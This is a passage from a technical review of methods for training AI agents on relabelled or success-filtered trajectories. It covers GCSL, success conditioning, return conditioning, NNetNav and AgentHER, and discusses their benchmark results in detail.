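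The proof that this converges also requires a filter: the developer may relabel a trace with a new goal only if the policy would have produced it with nearly the same probability when given the new goal as when given the original one. If the two probabilities can differ by up to a fraction ε, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this bound is 19,800ε, which is very loose. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments.

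On the control tasks from the GCSL paper, the correction brought a median improvement of only 3%. The gains were larger on less balanced data. The median improvement was 149% when the recorded agent took a deliberately poor action 95% of the time, and 62% when the goals came from a skewed range. The researchers who tested the correction suspect that the original tasks were accidentally easy because their data were close to uniform. Real instructions are unlikely to be so evenly spread, so the 2019 results may well overstate how well agents would do in everyday use.

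### Copying only the successes

If the agent always pursues the same goal, there is nothing to average over, and the developer can use success conditioning. With language models, this usually means *rejection sampling*. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the model writes several answers to each problem, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest before the next round.

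STaR, a method from 2022, works similarly but generates one answer per problem, always choosing the model's most probable next word, and restarts training from the original model each round. For difficult problems, it also puts the correct answer in the prompt so that the model can write reasoning that leads to it.

Selecting only correct answers favours easy problems. If a model writes four answers to each problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time contributes 3.6 examples on average, and one it solves 10% of the time contributes 0.4. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) attributes this bias to giving every problem the same number of attempts.

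Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what this procedure optimises. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that collected the traces, $Q(s,a)$ its probability of eventual success after taking action a in state s, and $V(s)$ its average probability of success from s. Copying the successes leads to

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Russo proves that $\pi_+$ is the exact solution to a *trust-region problem*. Methods of this kind look for the largest estimated improvement within a limited distance of the current policy, because old traces are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. Popular reinforcement learning methods such as PPO come from the same idea. The distance here is the chi-squared divergence,

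$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)},$$

which is large when the new policy often takes an action that the old one rarely took. Nobody has to choose how far the policy may move, because the data fix the limit through a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*:

$$I(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

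with both taken over the actions that $\pi_0$ chooses. Action-influence is high when the agent's random choices make a large difference to whether it succeeds. At every state, it exactly equals both the chi-squared distance between the two policies and the relative improvement from switching to $\pi_+$ for one action.

We can check this with the two-action agent. If it starts at random and pursues goal A, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Action-influence is therefore (0.4/0.5)² = 0.64. Copying the successes raises the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, which is a chi-squared distance of 0.16/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.64. The success rate rises from 50% to 82%, a relative gain of 64%.

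Russo's example has two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. An agent that plays both equally often wins half the time. Of those wins, 50.5% come from the better machine, so a policy trained to copy them plays that machine 50.5% of the time and wins with probability 0.50005. Always playing the better machine would give 0.505, so copying closes 1% of the gap. Action-influence is only 0.0001, because it hardly matters which machine the agent plays.

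In longer tasks, the relative improvement at each state is at least as large as the action-influence there, so exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse. When it fails to improve a policy, it barely changes it. A developer can therefore estimate the improvement before deploying the new policy by comparing the old and new policies' action probabilities on the successful traces, without collecting or labelling new attempts.

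The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. In a small batch, chance can remove a good action, as happened with the date field. Action-influence is also zero for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. STaR generates only one answer per problem, so it has no other answers to that problem to select from, and any gain must come from the hints or from carrying over what worked on other problems.

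### Repeating the selection

Russo left open where repeated rounds of success conditioning lead. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that for a broad class of problems, including ones with random outcomes, the policy converges to the best one that uses only actions the initial policy already took. An action that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

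Convergence can be slow. In a problem with a single choice, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best result grows at most in proportion to log(1/ε), but the constant depends on how close the two best actions are. With Russo's slot machines, each round multiplies the odds of the better machine by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the agent takes 230 rounds to reach the point where it plays that machine 99% of the time. For longer tasks with discounted rewards, Brun and Sun's upper limit on the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^p$, where p is at least 1 and can be arbitrarily large. Value iteration and policy iteration, two classic planning algorithms, need only about log(1/ε) rounds on the same problems.

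These limits describe the worst case. Brun and Sun see an advantage in the slowness because the agent's behaviour doesn't change abruptly. The agent also keeps trying every action it started with, so it keeps producing evidence about all of them. But the analysis uses exact success probabilities in every round. An agent that books hotel rooms would need fresh traces and success labels each time, and collecting them for 230 rounds would be expensive.

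### Luck

Many tasks give a score instead of a yes-or-no result. *Return-conditioned* methods, such as the Decision Transformer (2021), clone every trace and also give the policy the trace's *return* (the total reward the agent collected) as an input. After training, the developer enters a high return, and the policy takes the actions that came before high returns in the data.

This works badly when a high return was partly luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a gambling example with three actions, which the recorded agent chose equally often. One action always pays 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 half of the time, but it loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Among the traces with a return of 1, two thirds contain the safe action and one third contain this gamble. A policy that copies them earns

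$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, although it was told to earn 1. More data doesn't help, because the lost gambles have a different return and never appear among the traces that the policy copies.

Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of training reliably achieves a target only if knowing that the agent will achieve it doesn't help predict how the environment responds to its actions. A return of 1 fails this test because if you know the gambler ends up with 1, you also know the gamble will pay off. Their method, ESPER, groups traces so that knowing a trace's group doesn't help predict the environment's luck, then replaces each trace's return with its group's average. On the gambling task, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0, while ordinary return-conditioning earned −0.02 at best. ESPER also did better at Connect Four against a randomised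 opponent (0.99 against 0.80) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57).

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the damage. Suppose that each step departs from its usual result with a probability of at most ε, that a share α of the traces achieved the requested return, and that a task has H steps. The policy then falls short of the requested return by at most

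$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Because of the 1/α term, requesting a rare return can produce a poor policy even in a nearly deterministic environment. In one example, with ε set to 1%, action 1 always gives a reward of 0.99, while action 2 gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Requesting a return of 1 produces a policy that always takes action 2 and has an average return of 0.01.

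According to Russo, the developer has replaced the real objective with a different one, because defining success as a return of exactly 1, or above any threshold, doesn't match the average return. The remedy is to scale returns to between 0 and 1 and label each trace a success with a probability equal to its return. The chance of success then equals the average return, and the guarantee against getting worse applies again. In the example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, action 1 gets a success label 99% of the time and action 2 gets one 1% of the time. If the recorded agent took both equally often, the cloned policy takes action 1 99% of the time and earns an average return of about 0.98.

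These faithful labels can make progress slow, because action-influence is low when actions have similar average returns. A threshold can separate the actions more sharply. Russo simulated 100 actions, of which 99 had widely varying rewards that averaged 0.5 and one reliably gave about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds worked much better than faithful labels, because the reliable action nearly always passed them. Very high thresholds selected the volatile actions and made the policy worse than before.

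In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the recorded agent takes a good action, which succeeds 99% of the time, in only 1% of its attempts. Otherwise it takes a bad action that succeeds 1% of the time. An agent trained to copy only the successful attempts takes each action half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure because its success rate of 50% is far below the possible 99%. In Russo's terms it is a large improvement, because the recorded agent succeeded only about 2% of the time and one round of copying raised that 25-fold. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the developer can run another round.

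### The boundary with reinforcement learning

As the date-field example showed, a success label is a binary reward, so filtered cloning is a cautious form of reinforcement learning. Two results make this connection exact.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward of the new policy. They write it as an average over old traces τ, each weighted by how much more or less likely the trace has become. Since x ≥ 1 + log x for every positive x,

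$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[R(\tau)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

When R is 1 for the traces the developer keeps and 0 for the rest, the right-hand side is the objective for cloning the successes, so better cloning raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound gets looser as the new policy moves away from the old one. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to kept traces that have become more likely during training. A language model trained this way scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and did better than one that cloned the same data without the weights.

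Russo shows that the first update from cloning fresh successes is exactly 1/ρ times the update of REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, where ρ is the current success rate. The two methods differ only from the second update onwards, because REINFORCE collects new traces after every update, while success conditioning keeps training on the old ones until the policy matches them. Reusing traces saves a lot of work when attempts are slow or costly to label.

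Rejection sampling therefore still requires someone who knows which date the hotel guest wanted. Although its averaging step is a drawback, relabelled cloning avoids this requirement because the trace records where the attempt ended, and nobody has to judge whether that was a good place to end.

### What a reward adds

Training can use a numerical reward to give traces different weights, whereas a yes-or-no filter treats a barely acceptable result the same as an excellent one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes *advantage-weighted behaviour cloning*, which multiplies the log-probability of each action by the action's advantage, a measure of how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Qin and Springenberg use a simpler version that sets several quality thresholds and counts a trace once for every threshold it passes.

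A reward can also push the policy away from actions that failed. On average, this doesn't change the first update from fresh traces. Subtracting a constant from every reward makes the zero rewards for failed attempts negative, but a constant reward adds nothing to the expected update. The updates do differ in finite batches and when the policy trains on the same traces for several updates.

Xiong and colleagues compared rejection sampling on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to the average of several answers to the same problem. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, plain rejection sampling raised the average score on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. A version that corrects for changes in the model since it generated the answers reached 56.1%, and GRPO reached 56.3%. The corrected version learned faster at first, but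 its answers quickly became less varied and its progress slowed after about 100 rounds. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps keep the model exploring.

Not every failure is useful, though. In the same experiments, simple REINFORCE improved considerably when the researchers removed the problems for which all the model's answers were wrong. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that training on failures alone works if the model is already strong in the subject. On logic tasks where the model was weak, training on failures brought no noticeable improvement, and training on successes alone did better. This seems reasonable, since ruling out one wrong answer is informative only when few plausible answers remain. Negative examples can also destabilise training, because the policy can improve its objective without limit by pushing an action's probability towards zero. *Tapered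 Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that removing negative examples puts an upper limit on the objective.

Rewards also make it possible to assign credit over time. Suppose every recorded attempt from a hotel's home page found the right room but then failed at the date field, while other attempts started on the booking page and succeeded. Copying the successes teaches the agent nothing about the home page, because no successful trace began there. A value function trained on both sets of attempts can assign a high value to the booking page, based on the successes, and then to the actions that lead there from the home page.

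Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned cloning can't stitch traces together like this in general, even with unlimited data. In one deterministic task of $H$ steps that they construct, it needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ traces to learn the better first action, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that learn values only need the traces to cover the individual steps. In the paper's tests, value-based methods were clearly better at guiding a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, where the agent had to combine parts of different traces. But return-conditioned cloning could beat them at manipulating a pen with a robot hand when there were only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods caught up.

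Finally, training on a reward can move the policy away from the recorded behaviour. The cloning loss is lowest when the policy reproduces the selected actions exactly, so it penalises any departure, even one that works better. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that training without negative examples keeps the policy close to the one that collected the data, which limits its progress until the developer samples new traces.

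Russo compares how far different trust regions let a policy move toward a rare action. If the action has probability δ under the old policy and the limit on the distance is fixed, its highest new probability scales as √δ under the chi-squared distance and as 1/log(1/δ) under the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which some reinforcement learning methods use. For an action that the old policy took once in 10,000 attempts, these probabilities are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constant factors. Neither limit helps with actions that the agent never tries. The agent has to explore to find those, and a reward can then score what it finds.

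## NNetNav: exploring websites first and writing the instructions afterwards

GCSL takes its new goals directly from the states in a trace. But people give web agents instructions in words, so relabeling a web trace requires a language model to describe what the agent did.

### Instructions written too early

The more obvious approach is to write the instructions first. A language model reads a site's landing page and invents tasks a user might want done, an agent attempts them, and a filter discards the failures. *NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that many of these tasks are plausible but not feasible. For instance, deleting the first post in a forum sounds like a normal request but isn't always possible. The tasks also tend to be shallow, because the model has only the landing page to work from. For example, it can't write a task about Eric Bailey's contributions to a software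 project if that page doesn't mention him.

Having people write the tasks doesn't fully solve this problem. In *OS-Genesis*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o carry out 500 human-written tasks in Android apps. Agents trained on these traces did worse than agents trained on the same amount of data for tasks derived from exploring the apps. The researchers suggest that one reason is that the human-written tasks sometimes didn't fit what was in the app.

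*BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024), a predecessor of NNetNav, let a language model act on a page without an instruction and then had it write an instruction for the trace. The model carried out this instruction, wrote a new one for the second trace, and repeated these two steps for up to five rounds, until a filter judged that the instruction and the trace matched. Hindsight Experience Replay usually takes the new goal from the final state, whereas BAGEL bases the instruction on the whole trace.

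BAGEL put the most relevant of these examples in the agent's prompt instead of training the agent on them. This raised the average score on ten small web tasks from 46.8 to 61.0 out of 100. The score for choosing a date rose by about 20 points, because the examples showed whether the page takes a typed date or a click on a calendar, which a model can't predict. But the exploration was narrow. For example, every flight-booking example was for a flight in December. BAGEL also had no efficient way to search a large website.

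### From exploration to training examples

NNetNav adds a way to abandon unpromising exploration early. One language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each:

1. The *explorer* receives a description of a persona, such as a type of customer, and acts on the site as that person might. It has no instruction to follow.
2. After each action, the model compares the page before and after and summarises the change in one or two sentences.
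3. After every fourth action, the *labeller* reads the summaries and guesses what instruction the agent was following.
4. The *judge* reads this instruction and the same summaries. If it accepts the match, the pipeline stores the instruction with the trace so far, and the explorer continues, up to a limit of 40 actions. If it rejects the match, the episode ends.
5. For every page in a stored trace, the model chooses a new action, this time knowing the instruction.

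Ending episodes early relies on the idea that a complex instruction consists of simpler ones, so the beginning of a meaningful task should also make sense as a task. In a smaller experiment on WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, this rule ended more than 60% of episodes after 16 actions.

The published examples include the instructions "Find a kitchen utensil organizer" and "Find a kitchen utensil organizer within a certain budget", which could well come from the same episode. Suppose the explorer opens the kitchen category, scrolls down, goes back and searches for utensil organizers. After these four actions, the labeller writes the first instruction and the judge accepts it. The explorer then sorts the results and sets a price limit, and after eight actions in total, the judge accepts the second instruction. Over the next four actions, the explorer reads the privacy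 policy and looks at gift cards. No sensible instruction covers all twelve actions, so the episode ends, but the pipeline keeps the two examples already stored.

The last step then corrects the detour. On the home page, the explorer clicked on the kitchen category, but a model given the instruction would probably use the search box right away, so the training example pairs the home page with a search. A separate prompt adds a final "stop" action, with an answer if the instruction asks for one.

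So the trained agent copies what the model would do on the same pages once it knows the instruction, rather than what the explorer did. These new actions serve as the expert's labels do in DAgger. But the pipeline doesn't run them, so the next page in the trace still shows the result of the original action. For the main dataset, Murty and colleagues also had the model carry out each instruction two more times from scratch and kept whichever of the three traces the judge scored highest.

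Some clean-up does seem necessary. *AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on raw exploration traces from WebArena's copy of Reddit, and the model solved 3 of 26 test tasks. An agent then carried out the discovered tasks again, using the exploration traces as hints, and a model trained on the new traces solved 9. Part of the difference comes from the explorer's restricted set of actions, which didn't include scrolling.

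### The judge as a stand-in for a reward

NNetNav is "unsupervised" in that no human demonstrates tasks, writes instructions or labels outcomes. The judge still evaluates every trace, and training uses only the traces it accepts. This is success conditioning with a learned reward of 1 or 0, and the paper calls the judge an outcome reward model.

The judge's task is easier than checking whether an agent obeyed a user, because the labeller has already fitted the instruction to the trace. But the labeller and the judge are the same model and read the same summaries, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the explorer types 03/04 into a hotel's date field, which expects the month first, and the labeller writes "Book a room for the third of April". The judge reads that the field now contains 03/04 and accepts, so the pipeline produces a demonstration of the wrong date format. GCSL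 can't make this mistake because its new goal is the recorded state itself, not a description of it.

The judge's prompt also allows a score of 4 out of 5 for a task only a little more than 70% complete. Some of the published instructions are flawed. The one about the utensil organizer doesn't give the budget. Another is to add two products to a shop and then "start the process of adding a new customer", which sounds more like the point where the explorer stopped than something a shop manager would ask for.

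Every example in BAGEL had passed the filter, but when Murty and colleagues checked the examples by hand and removed the ones that didn't fulfil their instructions, the agent's score rose by another 7 points. Checks based on hand-written rules also make mistakes. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 judge models with experts on more than 1,300 web traces and found that rule-based checks reject many valid traces.

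### Results

Murty and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to collect 10,272 demonstrations, 4,695 from the five WebArena sites and 5,577 from 15 live websites. About a tenth had more than 20 actions. On the live sites, they prohibited logging in and submitting content, which limited the range of tasks. They then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on this data with supervised fine-tuning.

They tested it on 812 WebArena tasks, where programs check the outcome, and on 557 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites and has GPT-4V judge success from screenshots. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

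| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| WebArena sites | 16.3 | 28.1 |
| Live sites | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| Both | 14.9 | 34.1 |

These were the best results for unsupervised methods at the time, and slightly better than the 14.1% and 33.5% that GPT-4 scored without extra training. They are now mainly of historical interest.

Most of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model, since a model almost nine times as large as the student explored the sites, wrote the instructions and chose the actions. A smaller experiment, with GPT-4o mini as the teacher, separates the effect of the instructions from that of the explored traces. On WebArena, the student solved 4.2% of tasks after training on instruction-first data and 7.2% after training on NNetNav data. It solved 6.0% when the teacher carried out NNetNav's instructions from scratch and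 the student trained only on those new traces. Better instructions therefore account for more than half of NNetNav's advantage, and the explored traces for the rest.

Llama-3.1-8B also trained on its own traces, which it had generated, labelled and judged itself. A thousand episodes produced only 302 demonstrations. Training on them raised its success rate on WebArena from 1.0% to 5.3%. The model improved from 3.8% to 15.4% on the shopping site and from 0% to 7.1% on maps, but it still solved nothing on the other three sites. The shopping percentages are consistent with solving one task out of 26 before training and four after, so the whole improvement may come from a handful of tasks. The result suggests that a weak model can learn something from its own exploration, but the evidence isn't strong.

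Training on one group of sites helped much less on the other. The model trained only on live sites solved 9.6% of the tasks on the Reddit copy, compared with 26.3% for the model trained on WebArena data. Training on both datasets gave slightly worse results than training on only the matching one. The model trained on WebArena data scored 28.1% on live sites, more than six times the untrained model's score, though Murty and colleagues describe this transfer as poor. Some of what the model learned was probably general, such as how to format an action or use a search box. The best scores, however, come from tests on websites the explorer had visited, so they measure how well the agent adapts to a known site.

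### What later methods changed

*Learn-by-interact* (Su, Sun et al., 2025) starts with tasks derived from a site's documentation and tutorials, which usually cover what people want to do there. A strong model attempts the tasks, and a language model then writes new instructions for every continuous part of the trace. NNetNav only labels parts that start at the beginning of the trace, so *Learn-by-interact* is closer to GCSL. About 4,000 attempts on WebArena yielded 32,319 examples, and two judge models both approved 10,456 of them.

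Training on this data raised the score of Codestral-22B, an open model, from 4.7% to 24.2% on WebArena. With the same pipeline but the original instructions, it reached 10.2%. This comparison is the clearest evidence in this group of papers that relabelling itself helps, although relabelling also gave the model more examples to train on.

OS-Genesis explores more mechanically, using simple rules to choose what to click. GPT-4o then takes a single action, with the screens before and after it, and generates a larger task that the action could belong to. If a click opens a menu, for example, the task might be to change the app's settings. GPT-4o then attempts this task from scratch, so the instruction again comes before the trace and may be impossible to carry out.

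Sun and colleagues also keep low-scoring traces. Their judge scores each trace from 1 to 5, and training samples traces in proportion to their scores, so a trace that scores 1 appears a fifth as often as one that scores 5. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, their best model solved 17.4% of tasks, compared with 9.8% when it trained on data from a task-first method.

Another weakness of NNetNav is that its episodes are independent, so many revisit the same easily found pages. *Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) addresses this by keeping a map of the pages it has discovered and starting new exploration directly from them. It proposes tasks for each page, and a strong model gets up to three tries at each task. A task stays in the dataset only if a judge based on GPT-4o accepts at least one attempt. Weaker models then produce more traces, some starting from the task's page and some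 from the home page.

Gandhi and Neubig trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset separately. The model solved 8.3% of WebArena tasks without training, 18.8% with NNetNav's data and 21.7% with theirs. On 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 live websites, the trained models scored 4.0% and 5.3%, a difference of four tasks. *BrowserForge* (2026) notes that several agents proved weaker on this benchmark than earlier results had suggested.

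Recent methods do more to match each instruction to its trace. Changing an instruction during an attempt can keep it feasible, but the earlier actions may then no longer serve it. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) therefore changes the instruction only when it conflicts with the page or the agent gets stuck, and afterwards removes the actions that no longer fit. *SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026) revises the instruction and the trace together during the attempt.

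The SynWeaver paper also compares several of these datasets on a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Training first on descriptions of WebArena's pages and how they respond to actions raised the model's success rate on 226 tasks from 11.95% to 14.16%. Adding 1,000 NNetNav traces did not change that rate. Using OS-Genesis data instead raised it to 15.93%, SynthAgent's data to 16.81%, and SynWeaver's own 822 traces to 19.91%. These results suggest that NNetNav's examples are now among the less useful ones, although the test used only a fraction of the NNetNav data and the gap between the best and worst datasets is 13 tasks.

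Other researchers check the traces differently. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) returns to writing tasks first, but its judge evaluates each constraint in an instruction, such as the date and number of guests for a hotel booking. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) generates websites as finite state machines, which specify every possible state and how actions change it. This produced 11,663 verified traces on 29 artificial sites.

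Most of these methods still depend on a stronger model to produce the data. In the AutoSurfer experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebArena rose from 9.4% to 24.2%. GPT-4.1, which generated its training data, scored 25.8%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training limits the student to what its teachers can do, and they suggest that reinforcement learning on live interaction might overcome this.

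## AgentHER: turning failed runs into demonstrations of other tasks

NNetNav has an agent explore to produce new traces for a language model to label. Many developers already have a large stock of traces that they throw away because the agent failed to carry out its instruction. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) estimates that standard training pipelines discard 60–75% of the traces they collect, and argues that many of these failed runs are correct demonstrations of a different task.

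In one of the paper's annotated examples, the agent must find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that is open after 9 pm on Sundays and has a vegan menu. The city has no such restaurant, so the run fails. But the agent did find a highly rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu and report its opening hours. AgentHER keeps the trace and replaces the instruction with a request for the city's top-rated Italian restaurant that has a vegan menu, along with its rating and hours. AgentHER thus applies the goal change from Hindsight Experience Replay to natural-language instructions.

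### From a failed run to a training example

AgentHER has four stages. The first stage sorts failures into six types: incomplete runs, violated constraints, wrong results, tool errors, hallucinations and off-topic runs. It also gives each run a severity weight w between 0 and 1, with lower weights for worse flaws. Runs with invented observations or self-contradictory reasoning get less than 0.3, and AgentHER drops them. The restaurant run has a weight of 0.78 because its only flaw was a missed constraint.

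In the second stage, GPT-4o mini lists what the agent achieved and which facts it found, using only what the observations show.

GPT-4o mini then writes a new instruction that the trace would fulfil. The instruction has to sound like a real request, match the original in complexity and contain no claim that the observations don't support. GPT-4o mini also gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from another developer, then scores the new instruction against the full trace. AgentHER accepts the instruction if both scores reach a threshold, for which 0.5 worked best, and otherwise tries again, up to three times in all. The restaurant instruction scored 0.83 and 0.88. Ding uses two models because a second score from the same model wouldn't be independent. However, if every attempt fails, the published algorithm can accept an instruction that GPT-4o mini scored between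 0.4 and 0.5, without having Qwen score it.

The last stage turns the trace and its new instruction into a supervised fine-tuning example, whose loss is multiplied by w, and a preference pair.

### A preference between two instructions

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) usually trains a model on two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model. In AgentHER's pairs, the trace τ is the same on both sides and the instruction differs. If ĝ is the new instruction, g the original one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen copy, the loss for one pair is

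$$L = -w \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid \hat g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid \hat g)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid g)}\right]\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the trace becomes more likely under the new instruction or less likely under the original one. Training therefore also uses the fact that the agent failed, as GCSL-NF does with its negative feedback.

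The loss has a similar weakness in that it doesn't identify which step was at fault. Searching for Italian restaurants in Hangzhou is a sensible first step for both instructions, but the loss lowers its probability under the original one. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even if the trace becomes less likely under both instructions.

The usual justification for DPO doesn't apply here either. Its derivation contains a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when both answers share a prompt, but not when they respond to different instructions. The pairs still seem to help in practice, since success on WebArena fell from 26.5% to 24.0% without them.

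### Results on WebArena and ToolBench

Ding split WebArena's 812 tasks into 612 for collecting traces and 200 for testing. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on the first group, and the pipeline accepted 2,144 of the failures. On ToolBench, where agents answer requests by calling online services, Ding collected 5,000 failures and 2,000 successes. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that Qwen2.5-7B solved after training on different data:

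| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | 44.6 |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| The same failures, marked as failed attempts | 14.5 | 55.6 |
| Successes only | 17.8 | 61.2 |
| AgentHER | 26.5 | 72.6 |

Across four models, including GPT-4o, AgentHER beat training on successful runs alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. The gains were largest for runs that were incomplete or violated constraints, and smallest for runs with tool errors, where a crash leaves little to relabel.

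On WebArena, the 26.5% score corresponds to about 53 of the 200 tasks, compared with 36 for training on successes only. Ding averaged over three training runs, which varied little, but averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, the score has a standard error of about 3 points. The improvement over successes alone is probably real, but many of the smaller differences in the paper could be noise. For example, using one judge model instead of two lowered the score by 0.8 points, which is less than two tasks. The paper describes the untrained model's 8.2% score as deterministic, but 8.2% of 200 tasks isn't a whole number.

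Relabelling the 3,000 WebArena failures cost $2.98 and took 26 minutes. The paper reports another $4.20 for fine-tuning, but 4.4 hours on eight GPUs at its stated price of $1.05 per GPU-hour comes to about $37. Relabelling is still cheap if the developer already has the traces.

### How much the new instructions add

AgentHER's training set is also about five times as large as the set of successes, so some of the gain may come from having more data of any kind. In one of Ding's ablations, where the failed traces got random instructions, Qwen2.5-7B solved 20.4% of the tasks. Ding describes the random instructions as harmful because the score is 6.1 points below the full method. But it is still 2.6 points above training on successes alone, so the model seems to learn something even from badly labelled traces.

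Training on failed runs paired with their original instructions raised the score from 8.2% to 13.9%, although none of these runs did what the instruction asked. I think the most likely reason is that most of the individual steps were fine. About 63% of the WebArena failures were incomplete runs or violated a constraint, so the agent may have searched well and opened the right pages before going wrong. A model that copies these steps learns to format actions and navigate the sites, which the test tasks also use. GPT-4o also improved, from 13.7% to 18.0%, after training on these failures from the weaker GPT-3.5. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come mainly from copying a more capable agent.

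AgentHER also helped on a benchmark the model hadn't trained on. Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on WebArena traces, scored 66.6% on ToolBench with AgentHER and 57.1% with successes alone. Training on ToolBench's own successes gave only 61.2%. Ding takes this as a sign that the model learned to plan. It could also have learned more basic habits, such as when to stop and how to give a final answer. The transfer is surprisingly large, given that NNetNav's data from one group of websites helped much less on another.

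Since GPT-3.5 produced all the traces in the first round, the main result doesn't show a model learning from its own failures. Ding tested that in two later rounds:

| Round | Source of the new failures | Failures collected | Accepted | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 | 3,000 | 2,144 | 26.5% |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-7B after round 1 | 2,500 | 1,710 | 27.9% |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-7B after round 2 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 28.2% |

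The model's own failures added 1.4 points (about three tasks) and then 0.3 (less than one task). In a separate test, 2,000 more failures from GPT-3.5 added 0.7 points, so the small gains may reflect diminishing returns from adding more failures, whatever their source. Ding also suggests that a better agent's failures are harder to relabel, which fits the falling acceptance rate.

### How accurate the labels are

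Three annotators checked a sample of relabelled traces without seeing the original instructions. Of the 137 pairs that both models had accepted, they judged 133 (97.1%) to be valid. Given the sample size, the true rate is plausibly between about 93% and 99%. Removing the confidence filter increased the share of invalid labels to 15.0% and lowered success on WebArena to 22.3%.

This precision looks much higher than other researchers have found for judge models. *AgentRewardBench* measured how often experts agreed when a judge called a web run successful. No judge model exceeded 70% overall, and GPT-4o mini reached 64–67% on WebArena. A version of NNetNav's judge reached 52.5%.

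Much of the gap probably comes from the examples the judges are given. Of the 200 instructions in the WebArena sample, about 171 were valid before any filtering, because GPT-4o mini had written them to fit the traces. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of valid examples and 30% of invalid ones. If 85% of its examples are valid, 94% of those it accepts are valid. If only 25% are valid, as might happen when a weak agent attempts instructions written in advance, the figure drops to 50%. So the 97.1% isn't evidence that the same models could reliably tell whether an agent followed a user's instruction.

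Judges have improved since then. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 phone-agent traces, and the best judge matched the labels 90.9% of the time. People don't always agree on whether a run succeeded either. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer in 88.4% of cases in that study, and in 89.3% of the cases that a second expert checked for AgentRewardBench.

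The other annotated example in Ding's paper shows what a judge can miss. A user asks which of their open issues in a software project have had no updates in the last 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues and filters for those with recent updates, which leaves 8. It then answers that there are 8 open issues, all recently updated, and no stale ones. But the other three must be stale, so the agent could have worked out the correct answer from its own results.

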